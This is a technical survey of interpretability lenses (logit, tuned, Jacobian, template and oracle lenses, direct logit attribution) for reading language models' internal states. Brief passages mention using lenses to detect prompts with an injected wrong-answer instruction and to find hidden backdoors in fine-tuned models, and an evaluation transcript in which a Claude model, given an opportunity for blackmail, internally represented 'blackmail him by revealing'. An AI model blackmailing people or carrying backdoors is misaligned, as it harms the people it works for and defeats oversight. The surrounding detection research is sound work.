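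Content followed one layer later. On four-option reading-comprehension questions, pasting in the matching vector gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while pasting in a vector from another question kept accuracy near chance. The model settled on a specific language other than English only at about layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model, and concluded that English is a default that a later stage overrides.

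Their result is hard to reconcile in one respect with that of Dumas and colleagues, whose patch switched the output to Italian before the concept was in place. However, one experiment used single words and the other whole sentences, and some of the language pairs in the newer work, such as Norwegian and Swedish, are so closely related that a model may separate them late. Neither experiment depends on the lens, so at least some of the English signal is real. But that signal concerns which language to write in, and does not necessarily mean that the model forms English words at that stage.

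The measured strength of the English signal depends on both the method and the model. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same vectors: the logit lens, its trained correction, the tuned lens, and a statistical model that fits one cluster of vectors per language and compares new vectors with each cluster. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. On translation prompts, the English signal was strong in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23, and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three models.

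Bayazit and colleagues say they cannot determine which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. Their clusters may also mainly reflect traces of the input, because they come from vectors that the model produced while processing text in each language.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) examined French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences and found that words with substantial meaning appeared near English first. They also tested a practical consequence by steering the models, which means adding a vector to the stream to change the output. Steering worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the language of the task. This fits an English-leaning code, but the English vectors may just be cleaner because the models learned from much more English.

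*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) used the logit lens to score how consistently a model kept to one internal language when researchers added distracting text in other languages. On questions about geography and culture, the correlation between this score and accuracy ranged from −0.97 to 0.98 depending on the model and the languages, though each correlation was based on only five data points. If the lens showed the language the models reason in, lower consistency should have reduced accuracy more reliably.

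### Image patches inside language models

The lens is even less natural to apply to vision-language models. An image encoder turns each image patch into a vector, and a small trained network called a connector maps that vector into the space of the language model's token embeddings. The patch then has its own residual stream, as a word does. Earlier studies disagreed about whether these streams contain anything a person could interpret.

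Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that the method was at fault. They passed about three million image captions through the language model and stored the vector of each word in context at eight layers. To interpret an image patch, they find the stored vectors closest in direction to the patch's vector and return the corresponding words with their captions. For instance, a patch showing a building matched the word "stories" in a caption about a "building with many stories".

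GPT-5 was given the top five words for each patch and asked whether any fitted the image. Across 15 vision-language models, it judged an average of 68% of patches interpretable with this method, 32% when the comparison used the input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. The logit lens did especially badly in early layers, but in models built on OLMo it reached 60–80% in late layers.

Shared coordinates explain part of the gap. The nearest text vectors to the patch vectors entering the language model often came from middle layers, such as 8 or 16, and the patch vectors did not resemble first-layer text vectors. The connector had apparently learned to deliver content in the form that middle layers use, which $W_U$ decodes poorly.

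The remaining failures occur because the logit lens looks for the next word rather than what the vector represents. On a picture containing the word "couch", the new method returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato". Correcting the coordinates does not fix this, and the tuned lens did not improve results on image patches.

The 68% figure calls for some caution because a single match among five words was enough, and the matching word could refer to something elsewhere in the picture. All the candidate words came from captions, which mostly name visible things, so chance matches are more likely than with an ordinary vocabulary. However, GPT-5's verdicts agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 cases. Krojer and colleagues measured what a patch vector resembles, but did not test whether the readings affect what the model goes on to do.

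### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to repair the logit lens by learning a correction for each layer. The correction is an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

The constant $b_l$ and the matrix $A_l$ address different faults in the logit lens. The constant represents the average of what the later blocks would have added, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the output. In the coordinate-swap example, $A = R$ and $b = 0$ turn (1, 3) into (3, 1), so the lens correctly gives Paris.

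Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_l)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_w p_w \log \frac{p_w}{q_{l,w}},$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution over the vocabulary and $q_l$ is the lens's distribution at layer $l$. The target is the model's own prediction and not the word that actually came next. This removes the incentive to learn facts about language that the model does not know, a common worry about trained probes.

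Belrose and colleagues trained the maps on text from the same source as the model's training data where they could, and otherwise mostly on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each map started as the identity, so it initially matched the logit lens, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 66 million in all. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The maps are small because they reuse the model's own $W_U$. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix $A_l$ has about 590,000 entries, whereas a new output matrix for each layer would have 38.6 million.

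They tested the tuned lens on standard pre-norm transformers with up to 20 billion parameters. State-space and looped models raise separate problems. In the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families and in GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than the logit lens, which means its predictions were better. It was also much less biased towards particular tokens, and it gave readable predictions for the GPT-Neo prompt on which the logit lens had failed.

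The trained maps also provide a better test of drift than the covariance matrices. Belrose and colleagues applied the map for one layer of Pythia 12B to the vectors of another and measured how much the prediction loss rose. It rose only a little for nearby layers, and more for pairs whose covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and the rise in loss was −0.78). Neighbouring layers therefore use similar coordinates that change slowly with depth. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, as one trained on Vicuna itself, so further training of the model changes these coordinates little.

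### Does the model use what the lens uses?

A trained map could achieve low perplexity by using features that correlate with the model's output but don't help produce it. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the stream whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the vector's component along it with that component's average value. They then removed the same directions from the running model and measured the effect on its output.

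At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model, but even the directions that hardly affected the lens had some effect on the model.

A second test measured whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions, replaced the vector's components along them with values from another text, and compared the resulting changes in the two output distributions. The changes were more similar in later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

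These tests rule out the worst case, in which the lens decodes information the model does not use, but they do not show that the lens labels a feature correctly. Suppose a middle layer represents the planet Mars, later layers use this to answer "red", and the lens decodes the Mars direction as "red". Removing that direction lowers the probability of "red" in both the lens's output and the model's, so the lens passes both tests with a wrong label.

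### Translation or prediction

In the coordinate-swap version of the toy model, the vector (1, 3) after block 1 already contains the answer Paris in other coordinates, and the model ends with Paris at 88%. In the earlier version, the second coordinate meant "the landmark is French", and block 2 computed Paris from that fact, producing the final vector (4, 2), which also gives Paris 88%. A tuned lens gets the same training example in both cases, with input (1, 3) and target "Paris, 88%", so it learns to output Paris in both. In the coordinate-swap version it translates an answer the vector already contains, whereas in the earlier version it does block 2's computation in advance.

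Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because they wanted to know whether a model passes through English on its way to Chinese, and training would push the lens to replace any intermediate English with the Chinese output. Bayazit and colleagues later observed this kind of effect, and suggest that the tuned lens may partly shift evidence from the intermediate layers towards the final language.

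Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found the problem in Claude models. One prompt required the model to identify a planet and then give its colour. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. "Mars" sometimes still appeared in the tuned lens's list, ranked below "red".

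The paper then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. The tuned lens ranked these concepts lower than the logit lens did, and it recovered almost none of them on two sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. It still predicted the model's output better than the other lenses at every depth, as its training would suggest. The paper proposes a different correction, the Jacobian lens, which derives its map from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output.

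In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. Almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens's better predictions at those depths are therefore weak evidence of what the model has computed for a given text. Anyone using the tuned lens to find where an answer first appears should check whether it still gives that answer in early layers when it applies only $b_l$.

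### The case for the tuned lens

The tuned lens applies an affine map to the vector at one position, so it can replace later layers only where such a map can approximate their effect. It cannot account for information that attention will later bring in from other positions, and it cannot reproduce strongly nonlinear computation. Its output roughly estimates how much of the final prediction is already determined at that position and layer, which is useful if it isn't mistaken for a list of the model's intermediate steps.

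The tuned lens is trained to match a model's final output, but Belrose and colleagues found that it can recover better answers from intermediate layers than the model finally gives. They gave models example questions with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, which are unsuited to the logit lens, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at around 40–45% at an intermediate layer, then fell to chance at the output. An earlier study had used the logit lens to find similar behaviour in other models.

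The tuned lens also tracked a property that played no role in its training. For each question, Belrose and colleagues compared how early in training Pythia 12B's answer became fixed with the layer at which the lens's top answer stopped changing. Answers that the model learned later in training also tended to settle in later layers. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks with the tuned lens, and stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

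The case for using the lens to detect attacks is weaker. Belrose and colleagues took prompts from nine tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and tried to detect the altered prompts from the sequence of lens readings. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, but a simpler method that measures how unusual the middle layer's vector is did just as well. On the other four tasks, the simpler method was better on two, equal on one and worse on one.

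A pattern that appears under both lenses is less likely to be an artefact of either one, because they fail for different reasons. The logit lens can misread unfamiliar coordinates, and the tuned lens can add what it learned in training. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. Predictions for tokens that were rare in the training data settled at later layers than those for common tokens, under both lenses and in all five models. The gap between rare and common tokens under one lens was 0.73 to 1.25 times the gap under the other.

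The finding about rare tokens is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the lens. But copying involves no unspoken intermediate word, like "Mars", that a lens could skip, so agreement on this task doesn't test that objection. The same limit applies to a smaller check in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can be used to explain the behaviour of closed ones. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made little difference to its results on 100 prompts built from yes-or-no questions.

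The logit lens works better than the tuned lens for some uses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to predict the best layer for steering Gemma-2-2B, then checked the predictions by testing all 26 layers. The logit lens identified the best layer or came close for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens matched the best layer for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens was off by three layers, and steering there achieved 8% of the best possible effect. According to the paper, the logit lens does better because it measures the path that steering uses. A steering vector written in output coordinates can travel along the skip connections to $W_U$ without translation, so a lens that translates it first measures the wrong path.

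## The Jacobian lens: replacing the later layers by their average linear effect

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to a middle-layer vector changes the final vector, and averages this effect over many texts, whereas the tuned lens learns its correction from the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

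### Measuring what the later layers do

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $l$ and position $t$. The final vector at position $t'$ then changes by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta.$$

The matrix of derivatives in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian. The change can reach later positions, because attention copies information forward, but not earlier ones. The method has four steps:

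1. Run the model on a text and store its stream vectors. The standard lens uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, similar to the model's training data.
2. Compute the derivative of every coordinate of the final vectors with respect to the stream at every layer.
3. Average the Jacobians over all pairs of a position $t$ and a present or later position $t'$, and then over the texts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

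4. To read a vector, multiply it by $J_l$ and apply the model's own last steps:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

Step 2 takes one backward pass per text for each dimension of the stream, which would be 768 in GPT-2 Small, but each pass covers all layers at once. Afterwards, each reading takes one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one block before the end because including the last block sometimes made the readings noisier.

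The logit lens is the special case $J_l = I$. To see what it leaves out, ignore attention between positions and write $F'_k$ for the matrix of derivatives of block $k$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial h_{L+1}}{\partial h_l} = (I + F'_L)\cdots(I + F'_{l+1})(I + F'_l).$$

Each $I$ comes from a skip connection. The logit lens keeps only the product of the $I$s, while the J-lens also includes the blocks' responses to the vector.

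In the coordinate-swap example, block 2 turns every vector $x$ into $Rx$. The derivative of $Rx$ is $R$ everywhere, so $J = R$, and the lens converts (1, 3) into (3, 1). It gives Paris a probability of 88%, the same as the model does, without any training on the model's answers.

The other version of the toy model is less favourable. There the second coordinate means "the landmark is French", and block 2 uses it to compute the answer. Suppose that for each unit of this coordinate above 1, block 2 adds 1.5 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.5 from the second. It then adds (3, −1) to the vector (1, 3) and nothing to (1, 1), as before. The Jacobian and the reading are

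$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The lens gives Paris 98%, but the model ends at (4, 2) and gives it 88%. The lens overestimates because it has no constant term. It multiplies the whole vector by a slope, which doesn't account for block 2 starting to respond only above 1. Like the tuned lens, it also shows the answer before the model has computed it.

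### Why the lens averages over contexts

In a real model, averaging can prevent this skipping, because a concept affects the output differently in different contexts. Suppose that adding one unit along the direction for Mars raises the score of "red" by 2, but only in the 1% of contexts that ask about a planet's colour, and raises the score of "Mars" by 0.5 in the 20% of contexts where the name could come up. In a prompt about colour, "red" may have the larger derivative. But averaged over all contexts, the direction raises "red" by 0.02 and "Mars" by 0.1, so the lens labels it "Mars". In the toy model, the link from French to Paris holds in every context, so averaging makes no difference.

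Each row of $W_U J_l$ is the lens vector for one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this vector is also the best direction for steering towards the token across contexts, because averaging is linear. Among small additions of a given length, one along this vector raises the token's average score the most, if we ignore the division in the final normalisation. The same vectors can therefore be used both to read a concept and to change it.

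On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The intermediate results of longer calculations can appear in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, and 42 followed about eight percentage points later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching, which does not rely on the lens, showed that the three values affected the calculation at the same depths where the lens had shown them.

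### The readable band of layers

In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38% of the depth, its readings concentrate on a few words, and the same word often stays at the top across neighbouring positions. After about 92%, the readings mostly give the next token. These boundaries are approximate, because Gurnee and colleagues set them by looking at several statistics of the lens across 25 evenly spaced layers.

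Noisy early readings could mean that the early layers hold no content of this kind, or that the lens cannot read it. To look for a change without relying on the lens, the researchers filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input embeddings of two countries. They shifted the blend from one country to the other in small steps. In early layers the stream vector changed gradually with the blend, but from about 38% of the depth it switched abruptly from one country to the other. This shows that something in the model changes at that depth, but it does not rule out earlier content in a form that the averaged Jacobian misses, and the researchers leave this question open.

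### Swapping one concept for another

A swap tests whether the model uses the directions that the lens reads. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors of a source word and a target word, and let $V^{\dagger}$ be its pseudoinverse. Then $c = V^{\dagger}h$ gives the stream vector's two coordinates along these directions. The researchers exchange the two numbers, written $\sigma(c)$, and put the result back:

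$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The swap leaves everything orthogonal to the two lens vectors unchanged. In the example about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item's lens vector for that of another item in the category, one that was not among the model's ten most likely answers. The new item became one of the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

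That result follows partly from the definition of a lens vector, which is a direction that raises a word's score. The researchers therefore repeated the test with concept vectors obtained without the lens. To get each vector, they recorded the residual stream just before the model responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into the part that a combination of 16 lens vectors could reproduce and the remainder.

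| Direction used for the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | Trials in which the new item reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | – | 88% |
| Part built from 16 lens vectors | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

All the changes were the same size, so the strength of the intervention does not explain the difference. When the researchers also held the lens coordinates at their original values, the remainder had no effect. This is stronger evidence than the 88%, though the task was still to name a concept, which is what the lens is designed to detect.

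Swaps also affected reasoning. On 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept for another produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", which could explain this result. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers' own lens vectors at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap by about 17% of the model's depth, which would be surprising if it worked by inserting the answer directly.

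A test on 90 such prompts used separately constructed vectors for the intermediates. Swapping the part built from lens vectors changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. Holding the lens coordinates fixed reduced the 28% to 6%. The remainder therefore matters more for reasoning than it did for naming, but mostly because later layers turn it into content along the lens directions.

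The same kind of swap often fails. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swaps across different questions, such as replacing France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. They got the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swapping countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words never worked. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept's lens vector was only weakly present, so the model may represent small numbers in directions that the lens does not capture.

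A reading can also be correct but irrelevant to the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often regardless of the task. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been using a representation of the language that the swap did not change.

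### J-space

A vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can reproduce almost any stream vector. Saying that a concept lies along the lens directions is therefore informative only if we limit the number of directions. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of vectors that a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, can form with non-negative weights. An algorithm searches for the combination that best approximates a given stream vector.

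In the readable band, about 25 lens vectors typically improved the approximation more than random directions did, but they never explained more than 10% of the stream's variance beyond what random directions explained. Most of the stream's variation therefore lies outside J-space.

To test what this small part does, the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on grade-school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, perhaps because it could then read intermediate results from its own text.

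Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space to a global workspace, a proposed store in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes. The lens does not depend on that comparison. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes the lens from the J-space built from its vectors, and both from whatever internal working memory the model has, which J-space is meant to approximate.

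### How the J-lens compares with other lenses

On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens ranked those concepts higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, and larger for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. On the prompt about the colour of Mars, the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" in layers where the J-lens already gave "color". On two-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction for a word changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction for the same word.

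However, through most of the network, the J-lens's next-token predictions were further from the model's output than those of the other two lenses, even the logit lens. The J-lens is therefore better suited to finding intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out than to showing how early a prediction is fixed. Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful in practice, and it recovers many of the same concepts in later layers.

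They also tested whether their results depended on how they computed the average. One variant froze attention, so a change to a vector could alter what attention copied but not which positions it copied from. Other variants counted only the effect on the same position, counted only the effect on later positions, or replaced means with medians. The differences were small, although freezing attention sometimes produced directions with more influence on the output. A lens built from only ten texts beat the other two lenses, and using 1,000 texts improved it modestly.

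### From a small change to a whole vector

A derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies the entire stream vector by it. The successful swaps are some evidence that lens directions keep their effect for larger changes. They don't explain why the derivative should still be informative so far from the point where it was measured.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an explanation based on least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to data. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and later final vectors that follow from a stream vector $h$. The best linear fit to $f$ has the slope

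$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

By a result known as Stein's lemma, if $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution (the multidimensional bell curve), then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = W^*.$$

The average of the local slopes would then be the slope of the best straight-line approximation over all the vectors the model produces, so the lens would no longer depend on the assumption that changes are small.

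Without the condition on $h$, the average derivative can differ from the slope of the best-fitting line. For example, the derivative of $f(x) = x^3$ is $3x^2$. If $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. But if $x$ is always close to 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, while the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1, because $x^3$ is almost equal to $x$ near those two points.

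Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that the vectors in transformers are known to be far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Belrose and colleagues found two coordinates with such values in Pythia 12B.

Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the gap that appears when $h$ is not Gaussian, so the objection does not refute the mathematics. They also note a second error, from curvature that no straight line can fit. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they estimate that both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, which would help explain why the lens fails in early layers. But their estimate of the total error adds a squared error in the output to a squared error in the slope. These are comparable only if the stream's coordinates are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, so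 the extreme coordinates are a problem here too. The least-squares account is best understood as describing an ideal case, and it is uncertain how closely real models match it.

### What survives the average

Even if each Jacobian is accurate for its own text, the average may resemble none of them. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts that ranged from Swahili encyclopedia articles to recipes and code. The average Jacobian differed clearly from the individual ones, both in the directions along which it stretches vectors and in how strongly it stretches them.

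They then worked out which directions an average favours. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of its effect in the averaged matrix is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the final vectors. The factor $\rho_\tau(v)$, between 0 and 1, is the share of that effect that survives averaging over later positions in the same text. It is low if the effect varies between positions. The factor $\rho_c(v)$ is the share of the remaining effect that survives averaging over texts. It is low if the same change has different effects in different contexts.

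If a direction changes the output by +10 in 60% of contexts and by −10 in the other 40%, its average effect is only +2. It therefore appears weaker in the lens than a direction that always changes the output by +3, although its effect in each context is more than three times as large. A concept's absence from a J-lens reading is thus weak evidence that the concept has little effect on the model's output, especially if that effect depends on other parts of the text, such as a negation.

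The equation holds for any differentiable model because it follows from the definitions of the three factors, so Ostrow and colleagues tested whether one can predict those factors from the task. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables, and varied how the variables behaved. When one variable stayed predictable for longer than another, the lens ranked it higher in every run. When the variables moved around a ring at different speeds, the lens ranked the slower ones higher in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The predicted order also held when the meaning of a variable depended on the context, but the readings were noisier. The researchers have not tested these predictions in full-sized language models.

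Ostrow and colleagues also give two examples with the same Jacobians. The directions that survive averaging explain almost none of the stream's variance in one example and almost all of it in the other, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how important J-space is. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside J-space mostly involved syntax and bookkeeping. Averaging may partly explain this, since such features tend to change from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues propose recovering this kind of content with lenses that weight later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency, but they have tried these lenses only on their toy task.

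Position pairs also contribute unevenly to the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. They rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the readings, over all layers and positions, whose top ten words included a known intermediate concept. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, though it did not rise for two-step questions. With only the top 1% of pairs, it fell to 16.5. Weak pairs therefore add some noise, but the very strongest pairs are not enough on their own.

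### Results on open models

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large Claude models and do not know how the results change with model size. But they published their code, and other groups have applied the method to models with open weights. Zahedi and colleagues, for example, used a Jacobian lens to find "Texas" in their experiments on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides fitted lenses for eight models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) extends the method to models that run the same layers repeatedly.

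In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) test the lens on five Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They find a readable middle band of layers in each, where the lens often shows the first token of an unspoken concept. For example, they gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt describing the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should represent the concept of a black hole before answering "event horizon", and the lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24.

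Two modifications of the J-lens still use a single matrix per layer but estimate it differently. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* treats some quantities, including the variance used in normalisation, as constants when computing the derivatives. This is meant to stop errors from building up in the backward pass, a general weakness of gradient methods. The post reports that the R-lens substantially outperforms the J-lens, and by more in larger models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden backdoors in retrained models, describes the other modification, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens.

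### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector for each vocabulary token, so it cannot show a concept that takes several tokens to write. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black", and the reader had to guess the rest. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. One, the template lens, gives each whole word its own vector. To build it, they had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word itself. For each word, they averaged the stream vectors at the ends of its passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and multiplied the result by the inverse of the stream's covariance matrix. The template lens gave "blackmail" where the J-lens gave "black". Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector also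 changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German.

The template lens uses the covariance side of Stein's lemma, so it should behave much like the J-lens if the stream were Gaussian. In practice, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This suggests that the two sides of the lemma are not interchangeable in a real model, though the specially written passages may also contribute to the difference.

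The second extension, the oracle lens, does not need a word list, but it requires training two extra models. One proposes short phrases, and the other turns phrases into vectors. Training rewards the first model for phrases whose vectors reconstruct the stream. On the same kind of blackmail transcript, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". The phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's stream, after rescaling to give all directions equal variance.

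Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens needs much less preparation. It takes highly ranked tokens from the J-lens as possible first tokens of a phrase, and has the model complete each one with the original prompt in context. It then places each candidate phrase in a fixed instruction to remember the concept, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The method takes a vector for the phrase from the residual stream over that sentence and compares it with the stream vector being interpreted.

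They tested it on 2,400 two-step prompts whose intermediate concept was several tokens long, and counted a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in the readable band. The success rate, averaged over the five models, was 36.6% with first tokens from the J-lens, 54.5% with first tokens from the R-lens, and 21.7% for the template lens. When they added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, so the main difficulty is proposing the right phrase.

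The model sees the prompt while it completes a phrase, so it could propose the right concept without using the vector being read. Given the correct first token and the prompt, it did so 89.9% of the time. The ranking partly reduces this risk because it ignores how likely the model was to generate each phrase. Swapping the vectors of two phrases also shifted the model's answers in the expected direction, which guessing from the prompt would not explain.

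## Dividing the output among components: direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits each logit into one contribution per component, starting from the final sum rather than the running sum that a lens reads partway through the network. It does not need middle layers to share coordinates with the output, because it measures only what each component added to the final vector.

### The split

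Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that the components added to the stream at the last token position, with the token's embedding counted as one of them. A component can be a block, an attention head, a feed-forward part or a single neuron, whose vector is its activation times its output weights. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token $w$ is

$$z_w = u_w \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot \sum_i c_i}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{u_w \cdot (\gamma \odot c_i)}{\sigma},$$

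where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W_U$, $\gamma$ is the learned scale, and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the whole final vector. The $i$-th term on the right is component $i$'s score. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive this split and note its condition: every term must use the value of $\sigma$ from the actual run. Researchers call this freezing the normalisation. LayerNorm's learned shift adds a constant that belongs to no component.

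Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so researchers usually compare two tokens' logits or subtract the average logit over the vocabulary. In the two-token example without normalisation, the embedding (1, 1) contributes 0 to Paris's lead over Rome, block 1's output (0, 2) contributes −2, and block 2's output (3, −1) contributes +4. These sum to 2, Paris's lead in the final logits.

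One run of the model is enough to score every component, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. Models with several parallel streams need a modified split, which a later section covers.

A component's score estimates its direct effect, which is the change in the output if its vector were removed from the final sum while every other component's output stayed the same. An ablation instead measures the component's total effect.

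### An example with years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied a simplified version of the method, without the normalisation, to prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token here is a number above 32. GPT-2 Small handles such prompts well, on average giving valid two-digit years a total probability 82 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

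The attention heads that mattered for the task raised the logit of the start year, 32, most strongly, although 32 is a wrong answer. The feed-forward parts of layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) raised the logits of the years above it. Within layer 10, no single neuron favoured the right years for every start year, but the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons together roughly did.

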